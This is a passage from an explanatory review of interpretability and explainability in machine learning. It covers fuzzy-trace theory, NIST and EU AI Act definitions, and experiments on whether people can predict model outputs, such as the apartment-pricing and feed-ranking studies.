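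The example also shows that a gist can be wrong and that exact numbers may be needed to correct it. One model, a support vector machine, has a precision of 1.000, which means that every account it flagged was malicious. Broniatowski's expert distrusts this as "too good to be true", because a model can reach perfect precision by identifying only a few cases, and chooses another model. But the support vector machine's recall in the same table is 0.716, so it caught more than 70 percent of the malicious accounts. The perfect score may reflect some other fault, such as test data that leaked into training, but the suggested explanation does not fit the figures.

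In their own fields, experts rely on gist more than novices do. NASA engineers deciding whether to launch cargo missions used categories such as "costly" and "costless", and experienced doctors can choose the right treatment even when they get the probabilities wrong. Broniatowski concludes that systems should communicate the gist to their users. He considers fuzzy-trace theory better supported than its rivals, including the leading account of how people choose between risky options, but he has a stake in the theory because he and Reyna published a formal version of it.

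### Differences between people

How well people use precise detail depends partly on skill and partly on temperament. Psychologists measure both numeracy, or ease with numbers, and the tendency to question a first impression. A well-known test of this tendency asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the right answer is five. People who do well on such questions are less likely to change a decision just because the same choice is worded differently.

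In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) looked for these differences among users of machine learning. They recruited 86 people, some data scientists and others specialists in subjects such as botany or counter-terrorism, to try prototype software that builds models automatically. Forty-three completed at least one test and a long survey about it. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

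Four groups emerged, which concerned making sense of the output, being able to explain how the system had generated it, discovering new things, and using the charts. Scores for the first two had a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. One would expect this if interpretability and explainability were related but separate experiences.

This evidence is thin, however, because the analysis had 39 combined survey items and only 43 people, and the explainability group accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in answers. One item, about explaining the reasoning behind predictions, belonged almost equally to both groups. The survey also recorded how well people felt they understood a system, not how well they actually understood it.

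Among the 38 people who also took the psychological tests, those with higher scores for numeracy and reflection reported making more sense of the output. None of the traits predicted whether people felt able to explain it. Gleaves and colleagues had also expected data science expertise and a liking for effortful thought to help with interpretation, but the factors containing these traits did not predict it.

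A later experiment also measured performance. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, asked 205 online workers to use a system for detecting web links from coordinated misinformation campaigns. Those who found the system interpretable were better at telling the links apart, and they tended to have more mathematical ability and confidence. This does not establish that interpretability improved their decisions, because people who are good with numbers might both do better at the task and find the system clearer.

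How a system presents information can also matter. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) applied the theory to AI assistance for people searching for information. Verbatim feedback encouraged them to keep checking, and they explored more when the evidence was ambiguous. Extra checking helps when a mistake would have serious consequences but otherwise wastes time. In this experiment, "gist" and "verbatim" were styles of feedback, but in the original theory they are representations in a person's mind. A designer can choose the style of feedback but can only influence the mental representation, because each reader forms a gist of even the simplest message.

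### The antibiotic example

Broniatowski's fullest example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper respiratory tract infections. Antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses. The system uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the bank's loan formula does, and converts the sum into a probability. For one patient, it estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of bacterial illness and recommends neither further tests nor antibiotics.

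The explanation lists the coefficients, multiplies each by the patient's value for that symptom and adds the results. Broniatowski gives no figures, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose the formula starts at −2.4. It adds 1.0 for a fever, 0.9 for swollen lymph nodes and 1.3 for pus on the tonsils, and it subtracts 0.7 for a cough and 0.4 for a runny nose. This patient has a fever, a cough and a runny nose, so the sum is

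*z* = −2.4 + 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −2.5

and the probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^2.5) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percent. Anyone who can do the calculation can also see what would change the result. Without the cough, *z* would be −1.8 and the probability about 14 percent. In Broniatowski's account, the explanation stops once it has reached the probability and the recommendation that follows from it.

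The interpretation starts from the values that recovery is good and that side effects and harm to others are bad. The system would therefore tell the doctor that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that using them unnecessarily promotes resistant bacteria, which can harm other people. The recommendation is the same as before.

The explanation and the interpretation can change independently. If the developers replaced the regression with a neural network that also returned 7.6 percent, they would need a new explanation, but the interpretation could stay the same. If health officials used the original formula to estimate how many people in a city had bacterial infections, the explanation would stay the same, but the advice about side effects would be irrelevant.

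The interpretation also contains information that the model lacks. The formula does not cover side effects or resistance, so someone has to supply these facts and decide how much they matter. Broniatowski leaves open how much of this work developers could automate and how much would need specialists.

Calling the risk "virtually no chance" is also a judgement. A probability of 7.6 percent means that about one such patient in 13 has a bacterial illness. Broniatowski acknowledges that an experienced doctor might prescribe antibiotics anyway, because this patient is especially vulnerable or because it is better to be safe than sorry. The same figure therefore supports two gists that lead to opposite decisions, and whoever programs the system to report "virtually no chance" has already made part of the doctor's decision.

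The two kinds of account are not always this easy to separate. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm rejects a prospective tenant who has no rental history. He treats the missing history as part of the interpretation, since it makes sense as a sign of risk and the applicant can do something about it. But he also gives "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as a causal explanation that a person might offer. The same sentence can be a correct explanation, if the missing history really lowered the score, and a good interpretation, if rental history is a sensible thing to consider and the applicant can use the advice.

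### Giving an account and making sense of one

Zhong reaches a similar pair of definitions from research on how people share knowledge. That research distinguishes sense-reading (interpreting information one receives) from sense-giving (giving meaning to information for someone else). Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from an event, a model or an account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable.

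In the antibiotic case, a developer first studies the formula and the patient's data, which is sense-reading. The developer then selects what to tell the doctor, which is sense-giving, and the doctor interprets that message using medical training. Both the developer and the doctor therefore interpret. Zhong separately defines the doctor's step as the interpretability of an explanation, because a doctor may fail to understand even a carefully prepared explanation.

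This resembles Broniatowski's distinction, but Broniatowski separates the terms by whether an account is about mechanism or meaning, while Zhong separates them by whether people are giving an account or making sense of one. The message about benefit, side effects and resistance is an interpretation for Broniatowski, but for Zhong it becomes an explanation once the system presents it to a doctor. Broniatowski counts a bare printout of coefficients as an explanation whether or not anyone can follow it. Zhong would count it only if someone meant it to make the result understandable to a particular audience.

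### What it means for people to validate a model

In both versions, people are the final test of interpretability, but a person can validate a model in at least three ways. They may understand what the output means for a decision, be able to predict the model's output, or be able to judge from independent knowledge that the model's behaviour is right. A person can do any one of these without the other two.

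A driver who sees the "check engine" light understands the output because she knows to take the car to a mechanic. However, she cannot predict when the light will come on. She also cannot tell whether it is right, since the cause may be an electrical problem in the sensor rather than a fault in the engine.

Suppose the supplier of the coded loan tree had also replaced "lend" and "refuse" with "A" and "B". Anyone could still predict which letter the tree would give an applicant, but they would not know what the letter meant or whether it was the right answer.

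In the third case, a laboratory technician tests 1,000 patients for whom the antibiotic system estimated a probability of bacterial illness of about 7.6 percent. She finds that 76 of them have a bacterial illness, which is good evidence that the system's figure is right for such patients. She may still not know whether 7.6 percent is low enough to withhold treatment, and if she hasn't seen the formula, she cannot predict the figure for the next patient.

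The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two ways to judge whether a decision is right, by its results (correspondence) or by the process that led to it (coherence). The technician checked correspondence. The pneumonia model's predictions fit the hospital's records, but a doctor who objects that it treats asthma as protective is judging its coherence. Expert doctors who choose well despite mistaken calculations do better on correspondence than on coherence. Broniatowski suggests that designers aim for something similar, a "grey-box" model whose outputs could be justified by the system's purpose, as an expert's decisions can, without a complete account of the mechanism.

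These meanings require different evidence. A survey in which users report that the output makes sense supports only a claim about understanding, and only weakly. A claim about prediction requires experiments in which people try to predict outputs, and a claim about rightness requires knowledge that does not come from the model. Defining interpretability as making sense of a model's behaviour and checking it against what one knows combines understanding and rightness, so it requires evidence for both.

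Engineers also use the word "validation" more strictly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, adopts an international standard's definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. By that definition, a user's understanding counts only if the requirements include it.

### Is interpretability a fact about the reader?

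If interpretability depends on what the user knows, a model could become interpretable because its user took a statistics course. Critics can fairly ask how an engineer could build or certify such a property. A company could also blame its customers' poor numeracy when they find its model's output confusing. Gleaves and colleagues found a link between numeracy and making sense of output, which gives this worry some support.

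NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) classified explainability and interpretability under how people perceive AI systems, separately from the systems' technical attributes.

But a property that depends on people can also depend on the object. Whether a staircase is accessible depends on who needs to climb it, and builders can make it more accessible by changing its design. Similarly, if doctors with the same training understand one display better than another, the difference is due to the display. Broniatowski proposes measuring interpretability against the range of skills and traits in each intended audience. He compares interpretability to flexibility and resilience, which engineers design for even though they are also hard to measure in a standard way.

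This reply is convincing, but it limits what anyone can claim. A developer who calls a model interpretable must now say to whom and for what decision. Zhong similarly describes the definitions in *GFGE* as relative to the observer and as no substitute for a scale of measurement. A developer could also cheat by testing a system on statisticians and then selling it to the general public, so a test is useful only if its participants resemble the system's users.

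### Can a meaningful reading be false?

Suppose the algorithm rejected the applicant with no rental history mainly because of her postcode, but the landlord tells her it was because of her missing history. She spends a year renting a room to build a record, and then the algorithm rejects her again. The landlord's reason was plausible, meant something to her and gave her something to do, but it was not faithful to how the algorithm made its decision.

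Broniatowski could answer that an interpretation is about the output and makes no claim about the mechanism. This works for the antibiotic example, where the statement about side effects cannot misdescribe the calculation. Whether the drugs have side effects does not depend on how the system reached 7.6 percent. The answer fails for the rental example, because the applicant is told a reason for the decision, and a reason implies that the factor it names affected the result.

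Another answer is to require accuracy separately. NIST has also published four principles for explainable AI. *Can AI Explain Itself?* describes the draft version, in which one principle requires explanations that individual users can understand and another requires explanations that correctly reflect how the system generated its output. An explanation can therefore be understandable but inaccurate. Zhong suggests that developers record the source, assumptions and limitations of every claim that an explanation passes on. The landlord's statement would have no such record. Zhong adds that even a complete record does not establish that an explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it.

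Users can draw on their own knowledge to spot a reason that makes no sense, as with the classifier of religious posts, but not a false reason that makes sense. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when a model relies on an accidental pattern, such as a green background, a correct explanation should match people's expectations poorly. An explanation that matched them well would be easier to understand but wrong. *ExSum* suggests preferring the explanation closer to human expectations only when two explanations are equally correct.

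The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who would substitute interpretability for explainability, but it does not undermine Broniatowski's distinction, since he treats the two as separate requirements. Someone has to check the reason against the implementation before a user relies on it.

### Official use in the United States

NIST adopted a version of Broniatowski's distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. The framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It refers readers to his report. This version of the framework dates from 2023, and NIST is now revising it.

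NIST also distinguishes the three terms by the question each addresses. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what this means to the user. But the word "why" doesn't reliably separate interpretability from explainability. A rejected applicant who asks why often wants to know which facts lowered her score, and that is a question about the mechanism.

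The NIST framework also differs from Broniatowski, who defines explanation as independent of context. NIST recommends adapting descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill, which is closer to Zhong's view that an explanation always has an intended recipient.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses both words in binding rules but does not define either. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which it classifies mostly by their use. Annex III lists uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products.

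Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This link between interpretation and appropriate use is close to Broniatowski's idea of interpretation. Article 14 requires the people responsible for human oversight to be able to interpret the output correctly, so an overseer with a clear but false idea of the output would not meet the requirement.

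Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

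For the bank's rejected applicant, this might mean learning that the score decided the matter and that her debt was too high for her income. It does not obviously entitle her to the model's coefficients. So the law uses the word "explanation", but its requirements include much of what Broniatowski calls interpretation. The wording also does not explicitly require accuracy, although a court might well find that a false explanation is not meaningful. A US credit regulation that Broniatowski quotes is more direct, requiring lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

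Not all of these provisions apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation by the European Parliament and Council, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Under the amended EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

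Article 86 was not postponed, and the provisions that lawmakers left on schedule began to apply on 2 August 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. It is less certain whether anyone can use the right yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The European Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026). The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption could keep many existing credit models outside Article 86.

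These provisions cover generative models used for a high-risk purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "content" as a possible output, alongside predictions and decisions, and a new annex lists generative AI among the categories that official assessors of high-risk systems may cover. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applicants, Articles 13, 14 and 86 could all apply to it, subject to the dates above. They would not apply to the same model when someone used it to write a poem.

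Other duties apply to generative systems whatever their level of risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that providers must mark generated content in a form that machines can detect and that organisations using generative AI must disclose deepfakes. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. These duties require organisations to disclose that a machine produced a text or picture, but not to explain how it did so or help a reader make sense of the result.

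## Does seeing how a model works help people predict it?

Validating a model can mean three things, of which being able to predict its output is the easiest to measure. Researchers show people some inputs, ask what the model will do with them and compare their answers with the model's. These experiments suggest that seeing how a model works helps people predict its output when the model is a short formula. Seeing a longer formula can make their predictions worse, and even a short one has not reliably helped people make better decisions or notice the model's errors.

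### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call their three levels of evidence application-grounded (real users and a real task), human-grounded (a simplified task) and functionally-grounded (no people). For the first level, they recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones people wrote, since doing better than no explanation is a weak test.

In one form of human-grounded evaluation, participants pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. For the bank's loan formula, a forward question would be whether a certain applicant gets the loan, and a counterfactual question would be how much debt a rejected applicant must pay off to get it. *Do LLM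 Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a variant of counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations of their own behavior. People or other language models read an explanation and predict the model's answers to altered questions.

In both kinds of simulation, the right answer is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong about the world, so the tests measure knowledge of the model rather than of its subject. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted researchers to check the three types of evaluation against one another. The number of rules is a useful measure only if people do better with fewer rules, and success at a simplified task matters only if it carries over to real work.

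### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported the best-known experiments on disclosure, four studies with 3,800 people in total. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

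Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. One version of the model used two of these facts and the other used all eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose the coefficients and the apartments so that, rounded to the nearest $100,000, both versions gave the same prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how they presented the model.

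In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group worked without a model. The 2021 conference version of the paper gives these averages:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Their estimate for an apartment the model overpriced |
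|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

The first column shows that seeing the short formula helped people predict its output. Seeing the long formula made predictions worse, and the people who saw it made the largest errors of the four groups. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

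The second column covers ordinary apartments, where people with a model missed the true price by about $230,000 to $250,000 on average, against $331,000 for people without one. Those with a model would have been more accurate still if they had copied its answer. People shown the short, visible formula did not follow it significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, although the researchers had expected the short formula to be followed most closely. Participants did report more confidence in the short formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

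### Why the visible formula hid the model's mistakes

The most surprising result is in the last column of the table, which covers an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives it a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

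An invented apartment has no true price, so nobody can say exactly how wrong these estimates were. But the test also included a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Again, people who saw a formula made larger errors than those who did not, and people without any model were the most accurate.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in line with those of typical American homes. The results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

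Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. One was information overload, since a screen full of coefficients could distract people from the apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Someone who correctly works out that the model will predict $1.5 million has that figure in mind when she makes her own estimate. People who could not see the formula seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed too low a figure for its prediction. This mistake may have helped them estimate the price more accurately.

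The fourth experiment left out the guessing step so that participants could not anchor on their own guesses. It also showed some of its 800 participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula still corrected the model less than those who did not, so anchoring cannot fully explain the harm. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups when the warning was shown.

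These were short online tasks with members of the public and a single type of model, so they provide little evidence about a valuer who uses the same formula every day. The visible formula hindered participants while they were busy pricing apartments, but it helped the researchers, who had time and a reason to look for its flaws. They could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they could read the coefficient for bathrooms and see where it would go wrong.

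### Recent studies in which explanations helped

Two studies from 2026 found that explanations can help people predict a model, under fairly specific conditions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people forward and counterfactual tasks about a small neural network that used six attributes to judge either the quality of wines or whether mushrooms were edible. Participants saw a set of weights, a decision tree or both. The weights and the tree approximated the network as a whole, so participants did not see its actual calculation.

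Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. People predicted less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no such difference for weights. Counterfactual tasks were harder than forward ones because people had to reason backwards from the desired result. Differences in data and tasks could explain much of the disagreement among earlier comparisons of rules and weights.

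An explanation must also be accurate enough to help people predict the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a fictitious AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. The researchers had added a peak to the lines in one class and a dip to those in the other, and hidden both among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the line that supposedly decided the class, as a feature attribution would. The band did not show whether to look for a peak or a dip, so participants had to learn this during 20 practice rounds with feedback.

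For some participants, the band covered exactly the right part of the line. For others, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the right part. Average accuracy on 20 further lines was 69 percent with the correct band, and 62.5, 54 and 52.5 percent respectively with the shifted bands. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants did clearly worse with the 70 and 55 percent bands than with the correct one, but the study was inconclusive about the 85 percent band.

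Faithfulness therefore affected how well people predicted the model, but it did not guarantee success. Some people with the fully correct band did very well and others stayed close to chance, and Baer and colleagues could not say why. Less accurate bands mainly reduced the number of people who did well. With an overlap of 70 or 55 percent, nobody scored above 75 percent.

### Predicting a feed without an explanation

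In all of these experiments, some participants saw part of a model's workings or an explanation of them. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave people neither. They argue that people can predict even a very complex algorithm if it behaves like a concept they already have. For example, most people could guess which posts a large language model would label as political, even though nobody can follow its billions of parameters.

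According to their theory, people build an accurate mental model, an internal picture of how a system behaves, if and only if the algorithm meets three conditions:

- It is available if its concept comes to mind easily in that setting. Social media posts display their number of likes, and users expect feeds to take likes into account. Hardly anyone would think of counting commas.
- It is compact if its behaviour forms a single concept. People can combine likes, replies and views into "engagement", but a score made of likes, minus toxicity, plus recency does not add up to one familiar idea.
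- It is aligned if a person who applies the concept gets the same results as the algorithm. An algorithm that makes many errors fails this condition, and so does one that ranks posts by how funny they are if people disagree about that. "Aligned" here has nothing to do with sharing human values.

Each condition corresponds to a step in forming a mental model: recognising what the system responds to, combining those observations into one idea, and applying the idea to a new case. All three conditions depend on the user as well as the algorithm. For example, a filter based on US hate speech law might be compact for a constitutional lawyer but not for anyone else.

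Popowski and colleagues tested the theory in a preregistered experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from X, with about 50 people for each algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of 12 posts, six that their algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and could add more. They knew that the ranking might depend on the text, the time of posting or the engagement figures, but did not know which. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one that the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback on ten practice questions but not on the thirty test questions.

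For the five algorithms that met all three conditions, people chose correctly 85 percent of the time on average. For the other twenty, the average was 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Even the least predictable of the five, at 79.6 percent, was above the most predictable of the twenty, at 61.6 percent. The table gives some examples.

| What the algorithm ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned | Accuracy (chance: 50%) |
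|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest of all |
| Severe toxicity, scored by a deep learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 79.6% |
| Writing quality, scored by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 79.6% |
| Share of commas in the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes | About 60% or lower |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | About 60% or lower |
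| Number of likes, with random errors added | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly above 60% |

People could predict the toxicity ranking even though its algorithm was complex. It used Perspective API, a system that online platforms use to moderate comments. The comma ranking was simple enough for a short program to calculate, but people could not predict it.

In the statistical analysis, only meeting all three conditions at once had a significant effect. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6.2, beyond any effect of the conditions singly or in pairs. On this evidence, the odds barely improved when an algorithm met only one or two of the conditions.

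### What kind of disclosure would have helped

The experiment shows that people can predict an algorithm without being told how it works, but it did not test whether telling them helps, because nobody was told. A single sentence, "posts with the highest share of commas come first", would probably have made the comma ranking easy to predict.

Participants who described their algorithm's rule completely chose correctly 97.5 percent of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the rule, not applying it. Participants also kept returning to obvious candidates such as engagement, and 44 percent believed it affected the ranking when it played no part.

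Disclosing GPT-4o's parameters, however, would not have helped anyone predict the ranking by writing quality. People need to know what the algorithm ranks by, which can be stated very briefly even when the calculation is enormous. The apartment experiments fit this account fairly well. The two-feature formula was short enough to describe what the model did, while the eight-feature formula had more numbers than people could use.

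### Predicting without knowing why

Good predictions did not always come from the right rule. Of the 1,250 participants, 133 gave a description that largely or completely matched their algorithm, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. That is about half of the roughly 250 people assigned to those five algorithms, although the paper gives the share as 61 percent. On either figure, a large minority described their algorithm poorly, even though people predicted its rankings well on average.

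Many participants relied on cues that happened to correlate with the real one. In the test pairs for the algorithm that ranked posts by likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answer every time. One participant, whose algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views, put the post with fewer words first and was right 87 percent of the time. Two others, whose algorithm ranked posts by first-person pronouns, predicted the ranking almost perfectly by placing posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower.

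Baer and colleagues found the same gap with their wavy lines. Even among the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, only 14 named the peaks and dips when asked what the AI looked for, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Some who predicted well gave the wrong rule. People may struggle to describe a pattern they have learned to spot, so a wrong description does not prove they learned nothing. But a researcher who measured only predictions would have overestimated how well people could explain them.

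People can predict a model's output with the wrong rule as long as the cue they use usually agrees with the one the model uses. Suppose a user believes that her feed ranks posts by views, when it ranks them by likes. She will be right about most posts, because views and likes tend to rise together, but wrong about one that thousands of people read and disliked. The pairs in the experiment made such failures unlikely, because one post always came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. Participants never had to choose between two posts from the middle, where a rough idea of toxicity or writing quality would help much less.

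People who have the right concept of an algorithm can also mispredict what it does with unusual inputs. Someone who knows that an algorithm demotes toxic posts may not foresee how it treats a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting errors often requires knowledge of an algorithm's internals, and that their theory would need extending to cover this. They give the example of a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. This person needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate, while a casual reader needs to know only that the feed demotes inappropriate content.

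Even predicting a model's output perfectly would not show whether the model is right. In the case of the three-bathroom apartment, the people who could best predict the model's price were among the least likely to reject it.

### Are the three conditions necessary and sufficient?

Popowski and colleagues claim that their conditions are necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction. The claim of sufficiency is close to being true by definition, because people who recognise an algorithm's concept, hold it as a single idea and get the same results as the algorithm when they apply it will predict the algorithm correctly. The experiment tested whether the researchers could tell in advance which algorithms would meet the conditions for most people. They did this impressively well, because no algorithm ended up on the wrong side of the gap.

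The claim that the conditions are necessary is weaker, because some people used correlated cues to predict algorithms that failed one or more of them. An earlier version of the study had the same problem. People predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. Popowski and colleagues traced this to other cues in the posts. In a follow-up study, they chose posts without those correlations, and accuracy fell.

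They left this algorithm out of the main experiment, partly because of the correlations and partly because a ratio of two numbers was a borderline case of compactness. They report this openly, and the follow-up supports their explanation, but the main experiment still excluded a case that had been a problem for the theory. The likes ranking shows that correlated cues also helped people with algorithms that met all three conditions, so the 85 percent does not measure only how well people grasped the concept.

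The conditions are also necessary only if people have to work out the rule for themselves. Anyone with a calculator and the bank's loan formula can predict every score, even if income, debt and years in a job don't form a single concept. Popowski and colleagues could reply that telling people a rule makes it available and practice can make it compact. But if any rule that people manage to learn counts as available and compact, no experiment could show that the conditions are unnecessary.

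They suggest avoiding this by measuring the conditions separately from prediction. Researchers could ask users to list the rules a feed might be following, to see which come to mind. They could measure compactness by the length of the shortest description of what the algorithm is meant to do, and alignment by comparing its rankings with those of individual users. Such measurements would also show how fully a ranking meets each condition, instead of only whether it does. This seems warranted because people predicted the likes ranking significantly better than the other four rankings that met every condition, and its noisy version better than most of the rankings that failed one.

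## Should a model reason in ways that people recognise?

Popowski and colleagues found that people can predict an algorithm when its results match a concept they already have. A more ambitious aim is cognitive alignment, a match between how a model reasons or represents things and how its human users do. Its supporters argue that disclosing a calculation does little for people who think about the problem in other terms. If they are right, perhaps developers should pursue cognitive alignment instead of algorithmic transparency.

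### Three meanings of cognitive alignment

The phrase can refer to explanations, to internal representations or to reasoning, and a developer can achieve any one of these without the others.

Developers can fit explanations to how people think without changing the model. Jean and Le Pera (2025), in *Bridging Human Cognition and AI*, object that developers too often treat explainability as mere algorithmic transparency. Their paper matches technical methods to the ways people ordinarily explain behaviour. For example, a user who wonders what would have changed the result gets a "what if" comparison, and one who looks for precedents gets similar past cases.

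A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can measure how similar two lists are. As a simple test of whether representations are human-like, *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) suggests that the list for "bicycle" should be closer to the list for "unicycle" than to the list for "giraffe".

Human-like reasoning concerns the steps that lead from an input to an answer. Suppose the bank's loan officer starts by refusing anyone whose debt is more than half their yearly income. The bank's formula has no such step. It gives an applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 45 and 15 years in the job a score of 10 + 40 − 45 + 30 = 35, which is enough for a loan because the long employment makes up for the debt. The officer can follow this calculation, but she doesn't reason about loans this way.

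Reasoning in ways that people recognise is different from value alignment, which means that a system pursues goals people endorse. A program could copy a skilled fraudster's reasoning step by step and still serve goals that nobody else wants. A chess program can help a player win through plans that no player would consider. The two are harder to separate in moral decisions, where much of the reasoning consists of weighing values.

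### Training models on human similarity judgements

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained models that handle images and text to compare objects as people do. They started from 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people saw three objects and picked the one least like the other two. Earlier researchers had condensed these answers into 66 dimensions, such as how metallic an object is, and scored every object on each. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving out *k*, is

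p = e^*s*(*i*,*j*) / (e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + e^*s*(*i*,*k*) + e^*s*(*j*,*k*))

E and colleagues inferred the reason for a choice by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probability of that choice. Suppose the only dimensions were metal and food. A spoon scores 2 and 1, a nail 2 and 0, and an apple 0 and 2. The spoon and nail then have a similarity of 4, the spoon and apple 2, and the nail and apple 0, so the probability of pairing the spoon with the nail is 0.87. It falls to 0.11 without the metal dimension and rises to 0.96 without the food dimension. Removing metal changes the probability more, so metal counts as the reason. A language model then wrote a rationale based on that reason, and the researchers trained their models to produce the rationale followed by the choice.

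These rationales are reconstructed from a statistical model of the participants' answers, not taken from the participants' own accounts. A model that has learned to write "both are metal" may reach its choice in some other way. The trained models did agree with people more often than before, on 56 to 57 percent of about 454,000 new sets of three objects, where guessing would give 33 percent. E and colleagues also report that the models' internal activity became more similar to the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. However, before mapping the changes across the brain, they set every decrease to almost zero because they considered the decreases tiny and due to noise.

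The effect on general ability was mixed. The table gives scores on two standard tests, in percent:

| Model size (parameters) | MMMU before | MMMU after | MMBench before | MMBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.44 | 51.56 | 82.96 | 81.39 |
| 8 billion | 50.67 | 54.22 | 83.91 | 83.86 |
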